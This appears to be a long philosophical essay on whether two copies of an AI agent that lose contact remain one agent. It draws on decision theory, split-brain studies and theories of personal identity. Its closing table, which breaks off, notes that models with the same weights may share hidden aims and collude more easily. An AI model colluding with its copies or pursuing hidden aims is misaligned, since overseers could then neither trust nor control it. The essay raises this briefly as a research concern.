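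DiGiovanni replies that the answer depends on whether Beauty can bind herself on Sunday. If she can, she commits to taking only the first bet, because the two together are a sure loss. If she can't, then on waking she has to choose between the options she has, given what she now believes. The second bet is good by that standard, and her earlier objection wouldn't make it worse. He sees no reason to give weight to the outcome in which the coin landed the other way, because that outcome doesn't exist.

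He also thinks it strange to choose beliefs to suit a decision theory. Someone unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right would have to adjust their probability of heads according to how much they trusted each theory. Someone who became less selfish might have to change that probability too.

Refusing to update doesn't always protect an agent either. DiGiovanni notes that the proof in its favor assumes that copies choose alike exactly when they have the same evidence, and that each cares about the others as much as itself. He cites a case by Conitzer in which the first assumption fails. In a version with East and West, a random draw wakes East alone, West alone or both, each with probability 1/3. Their situations differ only in how their rooms look. Each copy that wakes picks left or right. If it is alone, left earns 3 and right earns nothing. If both are awake, left earns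 nothing and right earns 2 for each of them.

Always picking left earns (2/3) × 3 = 2 on average, and always picking right earns (1/3) × 4 = 1.33. Suppose East wakes and follows double halving. It rules out only "West alone" and considers it equally likely that it is alone or with West. If it expects West to choose as it does, left is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and right is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. Both copies therefore pick right, although the best plan is to always pick left.

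The second assumption fails in his own example. A coin is tossed, and a red jacket goes to one random person out of ten after heads, or to all ten after tails. Each person in a red jacket can accept a deal that earns $5 after heads and costs $1 after tails. For a selfish person judging in advance, accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = −$0.25, so the best plan is to refuse. Someone who sees the jacket and still puts heads at 50 per cent values the deal at +$2 and accepts. Someone who updates thinks tails is ten times as likely as heads, values the deal at about −$0.45 and keeps to the plan.

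These cases show that no belief rule agrees with the best plan everywhere, which is a good reason not to choose one's beliefs to match the best plan. Updateless decision theory picks the better policy in each case because it compares policies directly, so the cases don't count against it. DiGiovanni accepts that he can't point to a mistake made by someone who takes judging from the earlier standpoint as a basic principle.

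East and West have a stronger reason to take that standpoint than Beauty does on his account. They remember noon, they still want what the agent wanted then, and each knows that if it abandons the policy, the other probably will too. If the agent bound its copies before the split, DiGiovanni would also have them keep to the policy.

The agent can't list every situation in advance, and its copies may later be better placed to work out what to do. One reader of DiGiovanni's post concluded that such an agent should make itself updateless, so that its copies work out for themselves which policy would have been best from the earlier standpoint. DiGiovanni agrees, provided that the copies judge by the beliefs the agent held when it made the change. He therefore disagrees with the updateless view mainly about copies whose original made no such commitment, such as copies of an agent that someone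 copied in its sleep. His condition could be harmful if the agent's earlier beliefs were badly wrong, because the copies would keep using them to choose policies.

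## What do people with divided brains show?

People whose surgeons have cut the main connection between their brain hemispheres usually report feeling unchanged, whereas East and West know that they are separate. In laboratory tests, though, such a patient may correctly draw a picture he says he never saw. These patients are the nearest real counterpart to Parfit's exam candidate. After sixty years of tests, researchers still disagree about whether these patients have one mind or two.

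### The operation and what it leaves connected

An epileptic seizure is a sudden excess of electrical activity in the brain. It usually starts in one hemisphere, but in severe cases it spreads to the other and the person may collapse unconscious. According to Schechter's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (2018), surgeons reasoned that if seizures cross through the corpus callosum, cutting it might spare one hemisphere and keep the patient conscious.

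Surgeons have cut more of the connections between the hemispheres in some patients than in others. In a Californian group of patients from the 1960s, they cut the corpus callosum and three smaller connections. Later surgeons left some of the smaller connections intact, and often the back end of the corpus callosum too. Even the most thorough operation leaves the hemispheres partly connected, because it doesn't separate the structures below the cortex. One of these, the superior colliculus, receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both.

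After the first operations to cut the corpus callosum, around 1940, the neurologist who examined the patients found almost no mental effects. Schechter thinks the surgeon probably hadn't cut all of it, but she also blames the tests, which let patients use both hands and look wherever they liked.

In 1962 a patient named Bill Jenkins scored zero when he used both hands to arrange colored blocks to match a pattern. When two of the researchers, Joseph Bogen and Michael Gazzaniga, asked him to use only his left hand, he succeeded. The psychologist giving the test objected that patients were supposed to use both hands, and went back to the standard method. He was testing Jenkins as a whole, while Bogen and Gazzaniga were testing his right hemisphere, which controls the left hand.

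### A picture on one side, an answer from the other

Gazzaniga and his supervisor Roger Sperry developed experiments that present information to only one hemisphere and get an answer from only one hemisphere. This works because, while a person looks at a fixed point, each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of that point. Each hemisphere also mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. Normally the corpus callosum passes information between the hemispheres.

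In one of Sperry's experiments, a dollar sign appears briefly to the left of the point the patient is looking at, and a question mark to the right. The patient says he saw a question mark. He then closes his eyes and uses his left hand to draw what he saw, and he draws a dollar sign. When asked what he just drew, he answers without hesitation that it was a question mark. When he opens his eyes, he corrects himself, but he may say that he drew the dollar sign by mistake.

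Another test required something that neither hemisphere could supply alone. The patient J.W. saw the word "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) report in *Unifying control over the body* that his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. In the terms used for East and West, "hot dog" was only distributed knowledge. Someone with both words could have worked it out, but J.W.'s drawing put both on the same sheet of paper without combining them. An earlier pair, "bow" and "arrow", was misleading because a bow drawn beside an arrow looks like a combined idea even if each hemisphere contributed only its own word.

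Separated hemispheres can also learn opposite habits. In animals, Sperry's group cut the corpus callosum and the crossing between the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. They could then train an animal to choose O over X with only its left eye open and X over O with only its right eye open, and the two habits didn't interfere with each other.

### When the hands disagree

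For days, weeks or months after the operation, a patient may be unable to speak, or to follow spoken instructions with the left hand. Some patients say that their left hand does things they don't want it to do. They know that the hand is theirs and that something is wrong.

Most of this passes, but Schechter reports that patients often complain of some lasting "trouble with the left hand". It unbuttons a shirt the patient is trying to button, pushes away the paper he is reading, or takes things he doesn't intend to buy off a supermarket shelf. In *Split-Brain*, a joint review by researchers from opposing camps, De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) instead treat such incidents as anecdotes from the period soon after surgery. Nobody knows how common they are, because no one has systematically observed patients' behavior outside the laboratory in much detail.

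The conflict over the shirt could come from different aims or only from missing information. The right hemisphere may be using its hand to undress the patient because it hasn't received the information that the patient is getting dressed. East and West could undo each other's work in the same way without any drift. The anecdotes don't settle which explanation is right, since nobody can ask the right hemisphere what it was trying to do.

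### Cross-cueing

If an experimenter shows the word "cat" to a patient's right hemisphere and asks him to say it, he may use his left hand to trace C-A-T on the back of his right hand. The left hemisphere can feel the letters, and the patient says "cat". Researchers call this *cross-cueing*. One hemisphere makes a movement that gives the other information through the senses. Patients often do this without intending to, as when a patient glances at something on his left and brings part of it into his right visual field, where it reaches the left hemisphere.

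De Haan and colleagues describe a longer exchange with a patient called Joe. Researchers flashed a digit to his right hemisphere and had him guess it aloud, while his left hand pointed up for "higher" or down for "lower". He got the right answer. This looks like a conversation between two agents, but De Haan and colleagues also allow that Joe may have known the digit all along and needed help finding the word.

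Cross-cueing takes time, so researchers can look for it by measuring how quickly patients respond. When two patients had to say which of two numbers they had seen, they took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer if the number had gone to the right hemisphere. One of them, L.B., could name any number from 2 to 9, but larger numbers took him steadily longer. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Volz and colleagues can't say whether tiny muscle movements or connections deep in the brain carried the signal. Simpler information crosses faster. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, an analysis that pools fifty years of data, covers tests in which a patient only has to respond to a flash of light. After a complete cut, responding with the hand on the opposite side from the flash adds about 36 to 61 milliseconds, which is more than it adds in healthy people.

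### Invented explanations

Patients often give wrong explanations for acts that the speaking hemisphere did not start. The online encyclopedia article *Split brain* recounts the best-known example. A patient sees a chicken's foot on one side and a snowy field on the other, and chooses a chicken and a shovel to go with them. The shovel belongs with the snow, but when asked about it, he gives a reason to do with chickens.

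A recent patient, T.J., couldn't even form a two-by-two square of blocks with her right hand and kept making a row of three with the fourth block by itself. She said something was wrong with her vision, but she then completed five of six patterns with her left hand, so her eyes were not the problem. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), who tested her, call this an anecdote in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* because she attempted only two patterns with her right hand.

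These patients aren't lying, and their guesses are reasonable given what they know. A person who finds that his hand has picked up a shovel naturally assumes that he had a reason. A copy that shares records with another could make the same mistake. If East didn't know that West existed and found a payment in the ledger that it didn't remember making, it would probably conclude that it had forgotten its reasons, and might then invent some.

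### Answers from across the whole visual field

The standard account predicts that a patient can report something on his left only with his left hand. In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested this in two patients, using scans to confirm that the cut was complete. The patients had to report whether something had appeared, where it was, which way it was turned and what it was. They answered by speaking or by pointing with either hand.

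As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they noticed things anywhere in the visual field, and whichever way they answered, they did much better than chance on position, orientation and identity. This remained true when they said they were confident, which the researchers took as a sign that the patients were conscious of what they reported.

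The side on which a picture appeared still mattered. De Haan and colleagues report that one patient was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left, and much better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right. Answering with the left hand, the right hand or his voice made no difference. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious person who receives both parts. The review suggests that earlier patients who said they had seen "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't identify or name what appeared there.

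Volz and colleagues reply that the hemispheres may have been exchanging cues. An eye movement too small for an observer to notice can indicate where something is, but hardly what it is. In their reading of Pinto's data, when the answer had to come from the other hemisphere, the patients could likewise report a picture's position but not its identity. This is hard to reconcile with Pinto's own summary, which reports above-chance recognition of identity for every kind of answer.

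Pinto's group argued that cues would slow a patient down, but that crossed answers by hand took no longer than uncrossed ones. Volz and colleagues point out, however, that either hemisphere can direct either arm for simple pointing, so a crossed answer by hand may need no message between the hemispheres. That can't explain the spoken answers, for which response times would have been the best evidence, and Pinto's group didn't report them. Without those times, the study shows that the old rule about hands and sides is too simple, but not that one consciousness gave all the answers.

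### One centimeter of fibers

Bekir and colleagues tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and a fourth, B.T., who still had about one centimeter of it at the back. According to Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, B.T.'s surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped when a nearby artery became dangerously congested. Bekir's team expected B.T. to transfer visual information between hemispheres and little else.

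| Task | B.T. (1 cm left) | N.R. | T.J. | L.J. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Show where a finger was touched, same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Show the matching place on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
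| Name an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

B.T. performed like someone with an intact brain. The other three did well when one hemisphere could do the whole task and usually failed when the two had to cooperate. T.J. tried to name only one object with her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing there. Yet when someone touched that hand, she could use the same hand to show exactly where.

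Some of these results come from very few trials. The researchers count N.R.'s three correct names out of five as no better than chance, but random guessing among five objects would get at least three right only about 6 per cent of the time. T.J.'s touch results are much stronger evidence: 26 of 26 correct with one hand and 4 of 30 across hands.

Bekir and colleagues take their results as evidence against Pinto's claim of unified control. The two sets of results aren't quite comparable, because Pinto's most robust finding concerned where things appeared, while Bekir's patients had to indicate a number, a finger or a name. Bekir's patients had also had less time to learn any cues. The three with complete cuts were between six months and three years past surgery, whereas Pinto's patients were many years past theirs.

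Brain scans are consistent with B.T.'s performance. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres remained coordinated across the brain in patients with partial cuts, even when only one centimeter of the corpus callosum was left. This coordination broke down widely only after complete cuts. Since the deep connections were intact in every patient, they can't be enough on their own to sustain it.

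Why B.T. did so well is less clear. The researchers think his brain rerouted signals through the remaining fibers during the six years before they tested him. Some earlier patients with a similar remnant did show deficits, but their doctors had tested them within six months of surgery. The remnant may also need to exceed some minimum size. Nobody tested B.T. soon after his operation, so he may never have had any deficits.

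In the drilling example, one message from East to West helped as much as a full exchange of results. B.T.'s case also suggests that a channel can shrink a great deal before coordination suffers. But his channel was narrow only compared with the whole corpus callosum, which has about 250 million fibers. A centimeter of it may still contain millions.

### One stream of consciousness or two?

In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, Parfit presents the evidence for two streams of consciousness through a simplified, imaginary case. A patient looks at the middle of a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. Each half shows a question asking how many colors he can see, and both hands write "Only one". When the question changes to ask which color he sees, one hand writes "Red" and the other "Blue". Parfit concludes that the patient sees both colors, but in two streams of consciousness,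 neither of which includes the other.

Parfit rejects the objection that only the speaking hemisphere is conscious and the other works automatically. He argues that people who have lost the dominant hemisphere respond much as the other hemisphere does in split-brain tests, and nobody regards them as automata. Volz and colleagues also accept two streams of consciousness. They cite a study in which split-brain patients remembered two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, which people with intact brains could not do. In another study, patients found a target about twice as fast when the search area was divided between the two sides, as if two people had each taken half, while people with intact brains gained nothing from the division.

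These results show that the hemispheres process information independently. It is harder to tell whether there are two conscious subjects, because unconscious processes run in parallel in everyone. One alternative is that there is a single subject whose experiences don't fit together, which De Haan and colleagues compare to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto and colleagues report that a patient no longer combined the two halves of a scene automatically, and didn't notice this, but could still combine them deliberately. They conclude that automatic processing is divided but the conscious mind is still unified.

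Theories of consciousness disagree too, so they don't help to decide whether a divided brain has one conscious subject or two. Under integrated information theory, parts of a brain are separate conscious subjects when information is much more connected within them than between them, so the theory predicts two. Under recurrent processing theory, one mind can have experiences that it never brings together, so a divided brain could still have just one.

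### Partly one mind

A third possibility is that the patients' consciousness is unified in some respects and divided in others. Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, considers this in light of experiments by Justine Sergent, who showed one number to each hemisphere under conditions meant to rule out cross-cueing. Patients did no better than chance when they had to say whether the two numbers were the same, but they found it easy to indicate which was higher and were highly accurate. Yet two numbers can't be the same if one is higher. In a third experiment, patients comparing sizes could often tell when the numbers were equal, but an hour later they again failed to say whether numbers were the same or different.

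Sergent suggested that information about size crosses between the hemispheres while information about identity does not. If the same is true of consciousness, the patient experiences each number together with the comparison, but never the two numbers together. That is hard to imagine, because people normally assume that if two experiences each occur together with a third, they also occur together with each other. Hurley notes two less strange interpretations. There may be two separate minds that both have the information about size, or that information may be unconscious.

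Guessing may also explain part of the puzzle. In the higher-or-lower task, if the numbers are two different digits from 1 to 9, a hemisphere with only one of them can treat it as the higher one when it is above 5 and as the lower one when it is below 5. This works 78 per cent of the time with no information from the other side, so only accuracy well above that level shows that anything crossed. The same strategy is useless for judging whether two numbers match, so guessing would not explain the third experiment, where patients recognized equal numbers.

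### Two thinkers and one person

Schechter accepts that there are two thinkers in a split-brain patient, which she calls R and L after their hemispheres, but she argues that together they are one person. Her summary of the argument begins with the way patients talk. L, which does the talking, may ask "Why did I do that?" about something R did, but it never says that somebody else did it.

People usually tell themselves apart from others by their bodies. A woman feels one body from the inside and moves it directly, but only perceives other bodies. R and L can use this method to distinguish the patient from everyone else, but not to distinguish themselves from each other, because each feels and moves the same body. Schechter holds that persons must be able to think of themselves as the object of someone else's thoughts, which makes it possible to feel embarrassed or hold a grudge. R cannot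 feel shy in front of L, just as a person cannot feel shy in front of her own left hand. Since R and L cannot relate to each other as two persons, they live as parts of one person.

This answers an argument in the review by de Haan and colleagues, who think a conscious right hemisphere would probably have made itself known at some point. If R takes the whole patient to be itself, it has no reason to announce itself as someone separate.

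Many people tell Schechter that they would notice a second thinker in their body, but she asks how they would know. People struggling with an addiction may quit and relapse several times in a few hours, and they wonder what is wrong with them without suspecting a second thinker. Split-brain patients are also used to losing control during seizures, and they can attribute odd behavior to their brain surgery.

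The philosopher Luke Roelofs, commenting on Schechter's summary, wonders what a patient would think on reading it. The patient might start looking for the other thinker in the movements of her hand, and then ask which of the two she was. Schechter agrees that R and L could presumably work out on theoretical grounds that there are two of them, but her argument concerns the immediate way everyone else can tell themselves apart from others. A critic could still object that if there are two thinkers, their failure to notice each other reflects only what they know and doesn't determine how many persons there are.

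De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test. Researchers would ask a patient to choose freely among four options and to indicate the choice by imagining something, which a scanner could detect in each hemisphere separately. Unrelated choices by the two hemispheres would be strong evidence against a single mind. De Haan and colleagues also suggest that two independent agents would be very unlikely to keep making the same choice. That inference is weaker, because two copies with the same information and the same way of deciding will choose alike without any contact. R and L aren't exact copies, but they share a lifetime of habits, so some agreement between them would prove little. Time for such tests is short, because surgeons now rarely perform the full operation. Pinto told the University of Amsterdam in 2017 that the patients were "rapidly decreasing in numbers".

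### A partition that leaks

The two hemispheres share a body and surroundings, so they are exposed to the same conversations, meals and changes in heart rate. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, at rest and during fifteen minutes of film. Activity in the two hemispheres was more synchronized during the film, well beyond the areas that handle sensation and movement. The film could have had this effect without making the hemispheres communicate, just as two people watching the same match in different cities react at the same moments.

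A patient's two hemispheres start each new task with nearly the same recent history, and if one begins to do something unexpected, the other can usually see or feel it within a second. East and West receive different requests after noon, and neither can observe what the other is doing. That most patients live with ease is therefore no reason to expect copies in separate offices to manage equally well.

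In other ways the copies are better placed than the hemispheres. They have the same abilities, so East can use itself as a guide to West more safely than one hemisphere could with the other. T.J.'s left hand, for example, could arrange blocks, but her right hand could not. The copies also know about each other. If Schechter is right, neither R nor L has any thoughts about what the other knows, so both can hear a doctor's announcement without it becoming common knowledge between them.

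Her reason for counting R and L as one person depends on their sharing one body, so it doesn't extend to East and West either. East can tell itself apart from West by noticing which office it is in.

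## Do separated copies remain one person, or one agent?

Schechter counts two thinkers as one person because they share a body. East and West share no body, and neither do the two people in Wiggins's operation, who each wake with half of the same man's brain. Philosophers call the division of one person into two *fission*, and it leads quickly to a contradiction. Call the two people Lefty and Righty. Five claims all look true:

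1. Before the operation there was one man.
2. He is now Lefty. (If surgeons had transplanted that half and destroyed the other, he would surely have survived as Lefty.)
3. He is now Righty, for the same reason.
4. Lefty and Righty are two different people.
5. If Lefty and Righty are each identical to the original man, they are identical to each other.

The first three claims and the fifth imply that Lefty is Righty, which contradicts the fourth. Moyer (2007), in *The Paradox of Fission*, describes how other philosophers have tried to avoid this contradiction.

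| What happened to the original man | Claim given up | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| He is neither Lefty nor Righty | 2 and 3 | Derek Parfit |
| He is one of them, but nobody knows which | 2 or 3 | Roderick Chisholm |
| "He" was two people from the start | 1 | David Lewis |
| Lefty and Righty are one person | 4 | Douglas Ehring |
| There is no fact of the matter | That 2 and 3 must each be true or false | Mark Johnston |

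Chisholm's answer has an obvious weakness. In Wiggins's case the two halves of the brain are exactly alike, so nothing could make the man one of the two resulting people rather than the other. The answers of Parfit, Lewis and Ehring need more discussion.

### Does the original end?

In 1971 Parfit thought it absurd to regard the operation as death. Either transplant alone would have saved the man, so he asked, "how could a double success be a failure?" He compared someone who dreads division to someone who thinks that a drug that doubles his years of life would kill him. After a division the man still gets the extra years, but they run side by side.

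Parfit concluded that the man survives as two people without being either of them. One man can't be identical to two people, but people want more from survival than identity. They want somebody to remember their life, care about the same things and carry out their plans, and two people can do that for one man. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit later accepted that the original man strictly ceases to exist. He didn't think anyone should mind, because what matters in survival continues in both people.

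The strongest objection is that a person's existence would then depend on whether someone else has an equal claim to be him. If a nurse drops one half of his brain on the way to the operating theatre, he survives, but if she delivers it safely, he ceases to exist. According to the encyclopedia, if copying a brain's whole state counts as psychological continuity, then copying someone would also end them, even if it left their body unharmed. Likewise, if West had crashed at the moment of the split, East would be the agent that existed that morning, but because West kept running, East is a new agent. East can't tell which it is, because it would hear nothing from West in either case.

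Parfit could accept all this, since for him it supports the claim that identity isn't what people should care about. East has the same memories and aims whether or not West crashed, so nothing important to East depends on the answer. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit describes the natural reaction to this view: if nobody alive will be me, how can that be as good as surviving? He finds the reaction compelling but thinks it rests on a false belief about how much personal identity involves.

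Philosophers who think that people are animals avoid the contradiction more simply. On their view, a brain transplant only moves an organ, as a liver transplant does, and the man stays where he was, without a brain. Software isn't an animal, so this view doesn't help with East and West.

### Two people all along

Lewis compared a person to a road. Two roads can share a stretch and then fork, and anyone standing on the shared stretch sees only one. In the same way, Lefty and Righty share every stage of their lives up to the operation and then separate. Lewis said that when people count the patients who walked into the hospital, they count patients who are the same at that time as one, so "one" is an appropriate answer although there were strictly two. Moyer goes further and argues that in ordinary speech "the same person" always means the same at the time under discussion, so common sense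 can say without contradiction that one person will be two.

On Lewis's view, the number of people who exist today depends on what happens later. If an engineer makes a thousand copies of East tonight, then a thousand people are already reading East's ledger this afternoon. Parfit compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

His main objection is that the theory can't do what Lewis wanted, which was to agree both with Parfit that mental continuity is what matters in survival and with common sense that identity is. Suppose Lefty will die on the operating table and Righty will live to ninety. Before the operation they share a single state of mind, which is continuous with Righty's at ninety. If continuity is what matters, Lefty has everything that matters in survival. But none of those later years belong to Lefty, so if identity is what matters,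 he has only hours left. Lewis could reply that the shared early stage and Righty's old age belong to one person, but that person is Righty, not Lefty.

Kovacs, in *The Problem of Too Many Mental Tokens Reconsidered*, raises a newer difficulty about what the two people believe before they separate. In his example, Tamar has brain cancer, and surgeons divide her into Rightamar, who can expect to live at least thirty more years, and Leftamar, who will die within three months. Before the operation, Tamar believes, "I will get to see my children grow up." Two roads can share a stretch because a road consists of shorter stretches, but Kovacs argues that a belief has no such parts, since nobody believes the first half of a sentence and then the second. If the belief survives the operation in both women, there must have been two beliefs all along, one true and one false, and neither woman could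 have found out which was hers. The problem also affects rival theories of how people persist, and Kovacs says that every solution he has come up with seems to require giving up too much.

Counting two people before a split would also affect how to divide things fairly. Kovacs discusses a puzzle by Briggs and Nolan in which five people share a cake and one of them will later split seven times. If that person already counts as 128 people, most theories that aim to maximize total welfare imply that he should get the whole cake.

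### One person in two bodies

The remaining answer is that Lefty and Righty are one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit didn't consider this absurd, because his exam candidate also has two streams of consciousness at once. In a variant of this answer, Lefty and Righty are different people who together make up the original man, as the Pope's three crowns make up one crown.

Parfit tests the variant by imagining a duel between Lefty and Righty, in which three people would seem to be fighting, one on each side and one on both. If Lefty killed Righty, it would be unclear whether this was both a murder and a suicide, and whether one or two people were still alive. Parfit allows that people could learn to talk like this, but he thinks it far simpler to call Lefty and Righty a pair and find a new way to describe how each is related to the original man.

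The simpler version, with only one person, also handles the duel badly, because it implies that Lefty killed nobody. He would have lost one of his bodies, which is more like losing an arm, and a court could not convict him even if he had spent years planning the shot to inherit Righty's house. That verdict would be less strange if the duel took place a minute after the operation. Similarly, an engineer who deletes West at 12:01 erases only one minute of local history, much less than would be lost after twenty years of separate work.

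### How long does it take to become two?

Parfit said that only one person sits the exam because the candidate has one body and his mind soon reunites. Neither reason applies to Lefty and Righty, who have separate bodies and no prospect of reunion. They could live at opposite ends of the earth, and might not recognize each other if they met. By then, Parfit thought, it would be intolerable to deny that they were different people.

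Relying on reunion is awkward because it comes after the period in question. If the candidate has a fatal heart attack in the ninth minute, his mind never reunites. It would be odd if that meant there had been two people since the first minute. Parfit avoids this difficulty because he doesn't think the question must have a true answer. He compares it to whether England was the same nation after 1066. Historians can know everything that changed and still disagree about what to call the result, and we have the same choice in how to describe a mind divided for an hour, a year or a lifetime.

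We can measure how much of the original survives in each copy. Parfit distinguishes *psychological connectedness* from *psychological continuity*. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and it comes in degrees. Continuity needs only overlapping chains of such links. Parfit imagines beings that reproduce by dividing. The first being is as close to its immediate successors as a person is to himself tomorrow. It is also continuous with its remotest descendants, but it may be as distant from them as a man is from his great-great-grandson.

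Such beings would need words for degrees of closeness, and Parfit offers some. They range from "my most recent self" through "one of my distant selves" to "just an ancestral self", which describes someone linked to the speaker only through a chain of intermediate selves.

In this sense, East and West are each continuous with the agent at noon but not at all with each other, because Parfit requires the chain to run in one direction in time. At 12:01 they are almost exactly alike, but West has no memory of what East has seen since noon. Lefty and Righty can similarly share a past self without being the same self.

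Forgetting alone doesn't turn one person into two, since an undivided agent's links to its own past also weaken. After a split, those links weaken separately in each copy. If each copy keeps a random half of the memories it had at the split, the two will share only about a quarter of the original memories.

### One computer and 200 robots

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, ask what happens as a link gets gradually stronger, whereas Wiggins's surgeon separates the halves all at once. They borrow their example, which they call an *ancillary mind*, from Ann Leckie's science fiction novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer named Aleph orbits a planet and is in constant contact with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that computers can be conscious much as people are, and that consciousness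 depends on how a system processes information.

If Aleph did all the thinking, there would be one mind with 200 walking cameras. If the robots did all of it and Aleph only passed on messages, there would be 200 minds. If both did some of the thinking, the number of minds would depend on the signals between them. With limited signals that the receiver had to interpret, there would be 201 minds. With signals so fast and rich that it hardly mattered where a piece of thinking happened, there would be one mind spread over 201 places.

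In between, it is hard to say who is doing what, because the same exchange could be a discussion between colleagues or a single mind reaching a decision. For example, twenty robots might look at a field of flowers, and sixteen judge that half the flowers are blue while four judge that 70 per cent are. Aleph might accept the majority view or take the average, 54 per cent, and send the result back. The four might then give up their own estimate or settle on 60 per cent. Or a robot might form a plan of strength 3.4 to pick one flower while Aleph sends it a plan of strength 2.6 to pick another. The stronger plan wins, wherever it came from.

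Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that in some such systems the number of persons is indeterminate:

1. How many minds there are depends on how closely the parts exchange information.
2. The link can grow in tiny steps, from a clear case of 201 minds to a clear case of one.
3. It would be surprising if one tiny step turned 201 minds into one.
4. So somewhere along the way there is no definite number of minds.
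5. In systems as sophisticated as human beings, there are generally as many persons as minds, so there is no definite number of persons either.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider three replies. The first is to count bodies, which gives 201 persons however strong the link is. They assume this is wrong because they are interested in persons as thinkers, so they give someone who counts bodies no reason to change their mind.

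The second reply is that a system of robots might suddenly start to work quite differently at some exact strength of the link, just as water cools gradually and then freezes at zero degrees. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that this is possible, but they see no reason to expect it in every design, and even less reason to expect the jump always to fall exactly between 201 persons and one.

The third reply is that experience is all or nothing. Either it feels like something to be a given robot or it doesn't, so the number of conscious subjects is always a whole number, even if the machinery changes smoothly. But then one system could have a single stream of consciousness while another that behaves almost identically has 201, and no robot would notice anything when the number changed.

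Schwitzgebel and Nelson add a harder case. Suppose 200 robots share a box of circuits that produces 999,999 of each robot's experiences, while each robot's own circuits produce one more, such as a barely noticeable circle at the edge of vision. Then someone switches off the private experiences. If the 200 minds become one, they were separate only because of an experience as minor as a faint circle. If they remain 200, they now have exactly the same experiences, produced by the same circuits, and it is unclear what makes them different minds. A defender could still accept that the number of minds jumps suddenly, since the case makes this view look strange but doesn't contradict it.

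The argument also works in reverse. If strengthening a link leads through a period with no definite number of minds, so does weakening the link within one unified mind, with fewer signals, longer delays and finally silence. That period would last only an instant if a cable snapped, but it could last a long time for a mind spread over two spacecraft that slowly drift apart, so that each exchange takes a second, then an hour, then a year.

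The number of minds after the split depends on where the thinking happened. A robot that kept most of its memory in Aleph may still be able to open a jar but not know why it is doing so. Cutting the link might leave Aleph's mind and 200 helpless bodies. East and West each have a full set of memories and abilities, so they are two minds once the link is down. If they exchanged only ledger entries in the morning, they were probably two minds already, and the failure at noon affected only what they could do together.

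### Having to act as one

A company can act as one agent even though its members have separate minds, so copies with separate minds might still be a single agent. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Korsgaard replies to Parfit that people are unified because "you must act, and you have only one body with which to act". If the two halves of someone's brain disagreed about where to go and each sent its own signals to the limbs, the person would get nowhere until the halves settled the matter.

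She finds a second source of unity in deliberation. When people deliberate, they think of themselves as choosing among their desires for reasons, rather than waiting to see which is strongest, and so as something more than the desires. Most of what they choose, such as a career or a friendship, also takes time, so choosing it commits them to a future in which they carry on.

None of this requires an agent to be a particular size. Korsgaard notes that people often act in groups, and that two people who can communicate may become a single agent for some activity. She compares a person to a state, which citizens create by adopting a way to resolve conflicts and make decisions. An agent also doesn't have to be made of the same matter throughout its life. Thomas Nagel imagined a being whose body is replaced with a replica every year, and Korsgaard would count it as one person because it could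 still carry out long-term plans.

East and West aren't united by the need to act with one body. A body is stuck if two halves of a brain give it contradictory orders, but the two offices can make incompatible payments and both will go out. Once the link fails, the copies also no longer deliberate together, because each weighs only the reasons it knows about. By Korsgaard's argument, they therefore seem to be two agents from noon on.

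Her comparison with the state supports a more generous answer. A province cut off by a flood is still part of the state, and its governor acts for the state when using powers the constitution grants. A policy adopted before noon could serve as the copies' constitution. If it lets each office spend up to 50, the agent has acted when East spends 30. If East spends 60 because it decided on its own that a case was urgent enough, only East has acted. On this reading, the copies are one agent in whatever the policy covers and two in everything else.

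In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane (1997) argues that a person exists where there is a commitment to overall rational unity, which roughly means bringing everything within one point of view into agreement and acting on the result. Several human beings could therefore form one person, and one human being could contain several persons. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, a human being contains several persons when parts of that human being pursue their own unifying projects and are each committed to being rational.

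On this account, sharing an aim isn't enough to make copies one agent. Two gardeners who both want the park tidy are still two agents if neither tries to reconcile their plans with the other's. To be one agent with West, East would have to treat West's evidence and conclusions as bearing on its own decisions, but it can't learn what they are. Still, people fall short of full rational unity every day and remain persons, so a commitment to that unity can presumably survive a period when nobody can act on it. A copy shows that it still has the commitment if it decides for the whole group, as a copy in a green room does when it refuses a deal that its own calculation favors.

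The weakness of this kind of unity is that either copy can end it by changing its mind. If West decides at three o'clock that East's affairs no longer concern it, the joint agent no longer exists, though East may keep acting for it all afternoon.

### How people count AIs

AI researchers have to decide when two outputs come from the same AI, and they use different answers for different purposes.

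| What the two outputs share | Why it matters | After two copies lose contact |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Models with the same training may have the same hidden aims and find it easier to collude | Still shared |
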